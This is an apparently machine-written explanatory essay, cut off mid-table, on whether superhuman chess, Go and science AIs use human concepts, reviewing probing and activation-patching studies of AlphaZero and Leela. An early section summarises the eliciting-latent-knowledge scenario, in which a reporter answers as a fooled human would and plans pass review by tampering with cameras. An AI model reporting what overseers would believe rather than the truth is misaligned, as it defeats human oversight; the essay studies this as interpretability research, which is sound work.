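# What superhuman game and science AIs show about whether AI concepts diverge from human ones

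## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI systems now outperform the best people at chess and Go, at predicting the shapes of proteins, and at a growing part of mathematics. Anyone who wants to understand such a system or check what it is doing has to ask whether it uses ideas that people have. A chess program that beats every grandmaster might apply king safety and pawn structure more accurately than any human can. It might also rely on an idea that no chess player has a word for.

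Researchers use *ontology* to mean the set of objects, properties and relations that a mind or model uses to represent its world. A modern doctor's ontology contains bacteria and immune responses, while a medieval physician's contained four humors. The two could have discussed the same patient, but much of what each said would have had no equivalent in the other's terms. *Ontology divergence* is a difference between an AI's ontology and people's that makes translation between them partial or unreliable.

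### Ontology identification

*Ontology identification* means finding what in an AI's internal model corresponds to a given human concept. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, introduces it with a machine whose only goal is to make diamonds. The designers can define a diamond as carbon atoms each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon is ultimately made of ("unknown substrate"). Or they may know what a diamond is but not how to find one in the machine's model of its surroundings ("unknown representation").

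Suppose the designers of a diamond-making machine know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and write a goal that counts atoms of type 6 bound to four others of type 6. The machine then finds evidence for protons and quantum fields. A person would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. A machine that can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms cannot do this. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera, so the machine will try to make diamonds in the world outside that computer. According to Arbital, nobody had even a candidate formula for the commonsense update that a person would make.

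In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the problem to neural networks. In their scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those plans will look good only because somebody has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. So the designers train an extra output, the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

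But two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person, and the training set contains no such case. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of proposed fixes and find a counterexample to nearly every one. However, their method is deliberately pessimistic, since they reject a fix if it has a single conceivable failure, however unlikely.

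They also consider what a mismatch might look like. An AI might model atoms where people model solid objects, or use high-level regularities about society that don't involve individual people. They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI uses something nobody would recognize as an abstraction. They present this as a possibility, and think it equally possible that networks mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet.

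### Why the timing matters

No team of people could translate the contents of a large network by hand, so many hope that AI assistants can do it. Whether that can work depends a good deal on when AI concepts start to diverge from human ones.

Suppose AI concepts stay close to human ones until a system reaches *general superhuman capability*, meaning performance beyond the best humans across most intellectual work. Until then, very capable assistants would still use concepts that people share, and they could prepare a translation of more advanced systems' concepts before anyone needed it. If divergence instead appears earlier, in programs that excel at a single game or in systems weaker than people, researchers could study real examples today instead of hypothetical ones. But the assistants' concepts might diverge too, which would make them of little help as translators.

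Opinions differ on which of these to expect. The forum post *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* separates understanding human goals at a subhuman level, which its writer thinks ordinary AI progress will mostly solve, from translating into superhuman ontologies, which the writer considers harder. On Arbital's account, the trouble could start earlier, because a machine may well find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics, and that alone could break the link to the human concept. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method which works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning, as systems become superhuman "in key domains". A system can be superhuman in a key domain without being superhuman in general. These arguments are all theoretical, but we can check them against systems that already outperform people at something.

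The assistant plan faces another obstacle besides timing. Even assuming that the assistants are honest and good at science, Christiano and colleagues see a problem with the amount of computation required. Training a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, may take far less computation than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. If so, networks would contain more knowledge than the assistants could explain.

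### Four kinds of divergence

The question "Does the AI use human concepts?" is too coarse, because an AI can differ from people in at least four ways that need different remedies.

A *new concept* is one that the AI uses and people do not have. Similarly, traditional Polynesian navigators steer by tracking a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars, and the anthropologists who first asked them about it had no equivalent idea.

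An AI has a *different weighting* when it shares human concepts but ranks their importance differently. For example, two people viewing an apartment might both notice the noise and the light, but only one thinks the noise is a reason to turn it down.

An AI's concept has a *different boundary* from the human one if the two agree in ordinary cases but differ in rare ones. For example, two neighbors can agree for decades about who owns which field, and discover only when an airplane flies over that one of them thinks owning land includes owning the sky above it.

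An AI uses a *different method* when it reaches the same answers as people by a computation they do not use. Similarly, two cashiers can give the same change when one subtracts the price from the banknote and the other counts up from the price.

People would have to be taught a new concept, and they may or may not be able to learn it. With a different weighting, every term can be translatable while the overall judgment still puzzles a human expert. A different method is harmless if only the answers matter, but it could mislead anyone who relies on the AI's explanation of how it reached them. A different boundary is the hardest to detect, because the AI passes every routine check, just as both reporters pass their training in the vault, and fails only in a case nobody thought to test. Researchers found that superhuman Go programs misjudge certain ring-shaped groups of stones, which may be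 an example of a different boundary.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

There are also reasons to expect little divergence. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed that many different learners of the same world converge on the same high-level concepts. The argument starts with a box of gas. Chaos quickly scrambles almost all information about the exact positions and speeds of its many molecules, leaving only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for predicting anything far away.

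Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems allow such short summaries, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. He would test the first two by experiment and hopes to settle much of the third by proof.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply part of that proof. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. When can Alice be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be? Two conditions settle it:

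- *Mediation*: once Alice's variable is known, the separate observations tell nothing further about one another.
- *Redundancy*: each observation on its own is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions for distant parts of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any one part, and once it is known, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in another. The proof starts from the requirement that Bob's variable also account for everything the observations have in common. Alice's variable can be read off from each observation separately, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must therefore contain it. The converse also holds. Bob could choose either observation as his variable, so Alice has her guarantee only if her variable can be recovered from each observation alone. Both results still hold with small errors.

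The guarantee covers only observations on which Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, but a superhuman system is interesting because it predicts some things better than people do. The approximate version measures average error, so two variables could match closely on average and still diverge in rare cases.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* raised a broader objection, distinguishing a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that good short summaries exist, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set of them. Science supports the first, but rival schools within a single science count against the second, and alignment gets much easier only if the second is true. The commenter added that some ancient cultures had no number zero, and that people today might similarly lack a concept some future AI will find obvious.

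Wentworth's side of that exchange makes the hypothesis easier to test. Minds need not share every concept, since people on a tropical island may never use the concept of snow. But two minds should not have notions of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different, because natural concepts are supposed to be well separated. A few new concepts are therefore compatible with the hypothesis, while a different boundary for a concept that both minds clearly use would be stronger evidence against it.

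### Why games, and how AlphaZero works

Much of the evidence comes from board games, where match results, converted into Elo ratings, show whether a program is superhuman. People have also spent centuries writing down what they think matters in these games, and in chess some of this knowledge is already computer code. The conventional engine Stockfish scores a position by adding up features that experts defined by hand, such as material (the total value of the pieces) and mobility. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) could therefore use existing, exact definitions of human concepts instead of inventing their own.

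AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, is also useful because it never saw a human game. Language models and image classifiers learn from text or labels that people produced, so a human concept inside one of them may be a copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules, using the same algorithm for all three games but a separate network for each.

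The core of the program is a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. The *policy output* **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next move. The *value output* *v* is a single number that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

The program uses the network in a *tree search* to look ahead. Each pass starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favoring those that have a high policy probability, have led to high values so far, and have received few visits. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search uses the result to update the average value of each move along it. After many passes, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. Using more visits to choose each move generally makes the program play better.

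Training is by *self-play*. The network starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides using the search, and after each game it adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result, **π** is the probability the search gave each move, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The first term pulls the value output toward *z*, the second pulls the policy output toward **π**, and the third discourages extreme parameter values. Because looking ahead usually improves on the network's first estimate, the network keeps training on slightly better move choices than its own, and the next round of search starts from a better network.

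This loop overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training on DeepMind's hardware. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a later and fuller test, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. A program that searches a thousandth as much has to get more out of each evaluation, so any concepts AlphaZero has should be in the network.

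AlphaZero's play gives mixed hints about whether its concepts match human ones. During self-play, it independently discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings. Yet it also seemed to value material less than human theory does, and it gave up pieces early for gains that came much later. Moves alone can't settle the question, because two players may choose the same move for unrelated reasons, so researchers have to look inside the network.

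### Activations and linear probes

A network turns a position into its outputs in stages, called layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer for a given input are its *activations*. The chess network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 main layers, each adding a correction to the previous layer's numbers. No activation is labeled "king safety", and if the concept is present at all, it may be spread over many activations.

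A *linear probe* is a simple way to look for it: a weighted sum of activations, trained to predict whether, or how far, a chosen concept is present. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique. Take the concept "the side to move has both its bishops", and imagine a layer with just three activations. In a position with both bishops they are 0.9, 0.2 and 1.5. In a position without them they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose training has settled on the weights 2, −1 and 1, plus a constant of −1.5. The sums are then

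- with both bishops: 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.6
- without: 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.8

A standard function converts these sums to probabilities of about 0.83 and 0.14, so the probe gets both positions right. Two positions are too few to test a probe. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others, without changing the network. They repeated this at every layer and for many *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at different points in training. They also ran probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, because a probe that does just as well on those isn't relying on anything the network learned.

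A high score shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) calls this the central problem with probes, and cites earlier work in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, concepts that were irrelevant to the network's task. A low score is also ambiguous, because a network could encode a concept in a form that no weighted sum picks up.

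Probes have further limits in detecting the four kinds of divergence. A probe can score well on average over ordinary positions even when the network's version of a concept differs from the human one in rare positions, so it may miss a different boundary. A probe can also find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so the researchers who later extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters needed another way of searching.

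## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took some of the concepts for their probes from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, which has terms for material, mobility, king safety and threats (such as attacks on undefended pieces). They programmed the other 116 themselves. Many of these are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move.

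The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, enough that a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, McGrath and colleagues used a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, making the probe *sparse*, meaning that it uses only a small fraction of the layer's activations.

For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe by

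r² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

Here *c* is the concept's true value in a test position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average of *c* over all test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy was rescaled so that coin-flipping scores 0. Probes trained on random labels served as a further baseline, in addition to the raw board and the untrained network, and scored zero everywhere.

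### What AlphaZero learned and when

For many concepts, probes scored poorly on the raw board. They also scored poorly on the network from the start of training until about 32,000 of the million steps, when scores began to rise quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and leveled off by about the tenth. From 64,000 steps onward, probes at that depth predicted Stockfish's total score, which combines all its separate terms, with an r² above 0.75. A second network, trained from a different random start, developed the concepts in much the same way.

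To see how these concepts relate to AlphaZero's own judgment of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the value output *v* from the human concepts alone, using

*v* ≈ tanh(**w** · **c** + *b*)

where **c** lists the concepts' values in a position, **w** gives each one a weight, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to +1. When **c** contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights amounted to AlphaZero's own piece values. After 128,000 steps they had settled close to the ones in beginners' books, where a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Nobody had given the program these numbers.

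They then repeated the analysis with six of Stockfish's broader terms. Material began to matter after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, mobility and threats did not gain substantial weight until about 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, arrived at a similar order by watching games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he noticed improvement mainly in king safety.

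Finding human chess concepts inside AlphaZero is good evidence that some of them come from the game itself, since nothing in its training rewarded humanlike play. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this result, but humans and AlphaZero share the same exact rules and the same aim in chess, which makes convergence easier than it would be in other domains.

### Signs of divergence

Some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero later in training. Probes for Stockfish's threats term scored higher at first and then lower as AlphaZero became stronger. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of the pieces to the position, followed a similar pattern, becoming harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But when McGrath and colleagues probed for the difference between the two sides in a plain point count, it became easier to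 read in deeper layers. So AlphaZero still represents who is ahead in material, but perhaps without Stockfish's adjustments.

Several explanations are possible, and the probes can't distinguish between them. The later layers may discard information that the earlier ones have finished using, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. AlphaZero may also detect the same threats as Stockfish but weigh them differently. Stockfish's threats term reflects both which threats exist and how much each one matters, and the probes did well on specific threats, such as a possible capture of the queen.

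Some concepts are impossible for a linear probe to read, such as one that is present when exactly one of two activations is on (1) and the other is off (0). A probe with weights *a* and *b* and a constant *k* would need *a* + *k* and *b* + *k* to be positive, and *k* and *a* + *b* + *k* to be negative. But each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + 2*k*, which can't be both positive and negative. The network's next layers could still compute the concept easily from the same two activations.

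A sparse probe can also miss a concept that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of activations, one for each square, that are high when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. A sparse probe might keep only the weights for squares where this happens often, and so miss captures on the other squares. This may partly explain why the probes did disproportionately badly on concepts involving pawns, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

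Stockfish's formulas are also only approximations of what people mean. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for the total score was furthest from Stockfish's number. In the twelve where the probe was more favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes some of this into account without search. A human player would also notice that the queen could be captured, so on these positions AlphaZero is probably closer to people than the formula is.

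Later versions of Stockfish offer a clearer example, because they can evaluate a position with either the old hand-written formula or a small neural network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two on 100,000 positions. The best weighted combination of the hand-written concepts explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations. Hand-written king safety contributed particularly little, about a quarter of what it contributed to the formula's own evaluations. This could mean that the network has no concept of king safety.

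But Pálsson and Björnsson also looked at positions where the formula and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, and the network judged such attacks more realistically. They concluded that the network had found a better way to evaluate king safety. We can't infer from its divergence from the formula that it also diverges from a grandmaster's judgment.

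The patterns in AlphaZero's activations that nobody has been able to name are stronger candidates for new concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked for these with non-negative matrix factorization, which needs no human labels and approximates the activations on each square as a sum of a limited number of recurring patterns, called factors. They extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 layers. Some were easy to interpret, such as one in the third layer that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

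Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. Scores for human concepts had mostly stopped rising by the middle of the network, so these concepts explain little of what the second half computes. The later layers may contain chess ideas that people lack. They may also contain ordinary computations that turn an assessment into a choice of move. Some factors may be meaningless because 36 was the wrong number to extract.

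*Chessformer* (2026) describes a network design that the open-source program Leela Chess Zero has adopted, and reports that the network learns features for forks, pins and lesser-known patterns. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero without human labels.

### Opening moves

AlphaZero's opening play also developed differently from people's. McGrath and colleagues compared the two using *entropy*, a measure, in bits, of how spread out a set of probabilities is. White has 20 possible first moves, so the entropy is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all are equally likely and zero if one is certain.

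The entropy of AlphaZero's policy for the first move started at 4.32 bits and fell to an average of 2.86 after a million training steps, about the same spread as seven equally likely moves. In human play, the entropy rose over time. It was 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, because nearly everybody began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

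I would not infer much about concepts from AlphaZero narrowing its choice of opening moves during training, because an untrained network treats all moves alike and could hardly do anything else. McGrath and colleagues also point out that the human records combine many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's data follow one player from its first random moves. Noise added to the training games to encourage variety also kept some probability on every opening move.

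Their comparison of separate training runs is more useful. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. One is the knight move 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defense, and the other is the pawn move 3...a6. Many experts today consider them equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts, and the policy output gave the two replies these probabilities:

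| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each of the four runs settled firmly on one reply, with two runs choosing each option. Yet when McGrath and colleagues repeated the concept probes on a second run, the results were nearly the same as on the first. Two networks can apparently share most of the concepts that probes detect and still choose differently between nearly equal moves. An unfamiliar preference in a chess program is therefore weak evidence that it uses an unfamiliar concept.

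### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A successful probe may have found a concept that the network never uses, or it may have picked up a *confounder*, something that usually accompanies the concept in the test positions. Researchers usually check by changing the concept and seeing what happens to the output. This is hard in chess because changing one concept often changes another. For example, if White can capture a queen that is shielding Black's king, moving the queen to safety leaves the king in check. Researchers can edit the activations instead, but this may push the network into a state that no real position would produce.

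*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design, considers future moves without tree search. People consider future moves when they calculate a combination. A network might reach the same moves by a different method, for instance by responding only to how the pieces are currently arranged.

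The version of Leela they studied is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

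To test this, they used *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a piece added or moved. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. They picked alterations that affected the strong network a lot and the weak one very little, so that the effect would not come from simple patterns that both networks knew.

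The destination of the player's *next* move, like h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

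Jenner and colleagues also found that one *attention head*, a component that passes information between squares, often passes it from the later move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the player's next piece would land. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

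The probe shows that the information is in the network, and the interventions show that disturbing it changes the move. Together they make a much better case than either would alone. The result covers only difficult puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because solving them probably required look-ahead. They did not work out the exact procedure the network uses or test whether it compares different lines of play.

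In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that when a puzzle had two promising continuations, disturbing the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and less in other positions. A human player would probably describe all of these cases as calculating ahead, but the network seems to use different components for different patterns of moves, so its method is only partly like a human's.

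The network may compute a solution and partly use it, yet choose a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its computation ended after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the final output did not. They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and found the mechanism working much as usual. In 97 percent of cases, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the policy network chose.

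Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned bias toward safety. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change several of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, and found that the late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 in the direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, while shifts in random directions did much less.

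I think this is the best evidence so far that a human-defined chess concept corresponds to something that drives a strong network's choices. The evidence is still indirect, because Sandmann and colleagues found the direction by its effect on the moves, without first locating a representation of threats. They also expect the network to have features that Stockfish's terms don't capture.

The forgotten puzzles also matter for predicting a system's behavior from its activations. A probe could correctly detect that the network has found checkmate in two, even though the network then plays a different move. The error didn't come from the training target, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. A preference for safe moves that works in ordinary games seems to have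 carried over to rare positions where it fails.

### Unusual positions

McGrath and colleagues trained their probes only on positions from human games, so they could have missed differences between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones that appear in positions people rarely reach.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), tried to test this with Chess960, a variant that makes memorized openings useless by shuffling the pieces on each side's back row at the start. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but, according to them, drops closer to amateur level at Chess960. For standard chess, they used an existing set of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme. They also had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions,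 40 for each of six concepts.

When they trained sparse probes on standard positions, accuracy was lower on Chess960 for every concept. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
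| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues also probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The sparse probe's accuracy was typically around 80 to 85 percent in the early layers and fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns, and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien representations" as those layers get better at choosing moves.

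I don't think the figures support such a strong conclusion. The paper describes the loss on Chess960 as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops across its three types of probe range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Part of the loss may also come from the probe. A probe trained on standard positions could rely on something that accompanies knight outposts there but not in Chess960, even if the network's own concept stays intact. Training on Chess960 alone often gave even worse results, but 240 positions are very few for a layer with 1,024 activations per token.

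The decline across layers is also ambiguous. Lomasov and colleagues report no scores for the raw board or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the early accuracy comes from what the network learned. Their input also includes the move the network chose. If that move advances the a-pawn, an early-layer probe for "advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn" may mostly be detecting the move in the input. Two of their three probes use only the activations from which the network estimates how good that move is, and by layer 15 the network may no longer need those activations to encode why the move is good. AlphaZero's later layers also lost readable information about threats and material, possibly because the network discarded it after use.

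Evidence from play is more encouraging. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a chess transformer of the same size and tested it in situations very different from its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. At Chess960 it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than conventional programs that search. The gap was smaller in online games against people.

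Legal and sensible moves don't prove that a concept has kept its human meaning, since a network could find them in other ways. A better test would repeat Jenner and colleagues' interventions on Chess960 positions, to see whether the same activations still influence the same choices. Another approach is to search for positions that a strong program badly misjudges, rather than rely on Chess960's random starting positions to produce them.

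## New chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Probes find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero without human labels. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, contains more of the chess positions and the players' comments.

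"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever has it with new tasks and contains nothing superfluous. The paper also assumes that the network stores each concept as a direction in its activations, which a list of weights can represent, as in a linear probe. Its method would miss concepts stored in any other way.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's choices

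AlphaZero's tree search compares many lines of play and settles on one. Schut and colleagues reasoned that a concept usually lies behind the preference. Perhaps the pieces become more active in the chosen line than in a rejected one. If so, some weighted sum of activations should be higher at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected line. Many weighted sums would fit, and they look for the sparsest by solving

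minimize ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ for every *t* ≤ *T*

Here **v** is the list of weights, **z**ₜ⁺ holds the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ those after *t* moves of the rejected line. *T* is the number of moves compared, either 5 or 10 in the preprint. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and minimizing it pushes most of the weights to zero.

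Taken literally, these inequalities also hold when every weight is zero, so a working version has to demand some minimum lead for the chosen line. Suppose the lead must be at least 1, and imagine a layer with only two activations:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

With weights *a* and *b*, the conditions are 2*a* + *b* ≥ 1 and 2*a* − *b* ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4*a* ≥ 2, so *a* must be at least 0.5, and the solution with the smallest weights is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0. The chosen line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 after the first move, and 2 against 1 after the second. The second activation gets zero weight because it is higher in the chosen line after one move and lower after the next, so it can't consistently explain the choice.

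Schut and colleagues also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it at later moves. They skip pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

Even so, a real layer has 16,384 activations and one position supplies at most a few dozen comparisons, so some set of weights will nearly always fit by chance. A meaningful concept should apply in other positions too, so the researchers search AlphaZero's games for *prototypes*, positions in which the same weights favor the chosen line at every step. Meaningless weights can also pass this test by chance. If they had an even chance of passing each of five independent comparisons, they would pass all five in 1 position out of 32. The true rate is probably higher because successive positions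 in a line are very similar.

The method works on concepts that people already know. In the preprint, vectors fitted to labeled positions at layer 19 satisfied their constraints in 99 percent of new cases for the presence of a piece, 92 percent for strategic themes such as open files, and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence that the network uses the known concepts, but it doesn't show whether the network also uses the unfamiliar ones.

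### Filtering the candidates

To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues compared the final network with a checkpoint 75 Elo points weaker, a large gap at this level. They simulated 1,308 games and kept the 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves. This filter removes basic chess knowledge, which both versions have, but not everything grandmasters know, because the stronger version could prefer a different move by applying a familiar idea more accurately.

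They next tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that could play chess but seldom chose the final version's move on the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often it picked the final version's move on others it had not seen.

In the published examples, a student that made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students taught with prototypes also did better than them when tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better training material for chess in general, and only part of the gain can count as learning a particular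 concept.

For each concept, the researchers used as the student the latest checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's top move less than 20 percent of the time. This rule eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. That figure depends on how they chose the student, and a different cutoff would have given a different number, so it is not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody can teach.

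Finally, they gave each remaining concept a novelty score. They took the activations from a sample of grandmaster games and worked out the main directions in which those activations vary. They did the same for AlphaZero's games. Then they tried to rebuild the concept's vector **v** from each set of directions:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²

The **u**ᵢʰ are directions from human games, the **u**ᵢᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and each sum uses the first *k* of its set. βᵢ and γᵢ are the multiples that give the closest match to the concept. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games match the concept more closely than those from human games do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of *k* tested, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

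This is a weak test of whether a concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues fitted the vectors to AlphaZero's games, which gives the directions from those games an advantage. A concept that every grandmaster knows could also pass if the positions that call for it rarely come up in human games.

### What the rank comparison can show

Before searching for new concepts, the researchers checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, then calculated the *rank* of the activations at several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points. For example, points on a flat sheet of paper have rank two, even though the room containing the paper has three dimensions.

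| | Grandmaster games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
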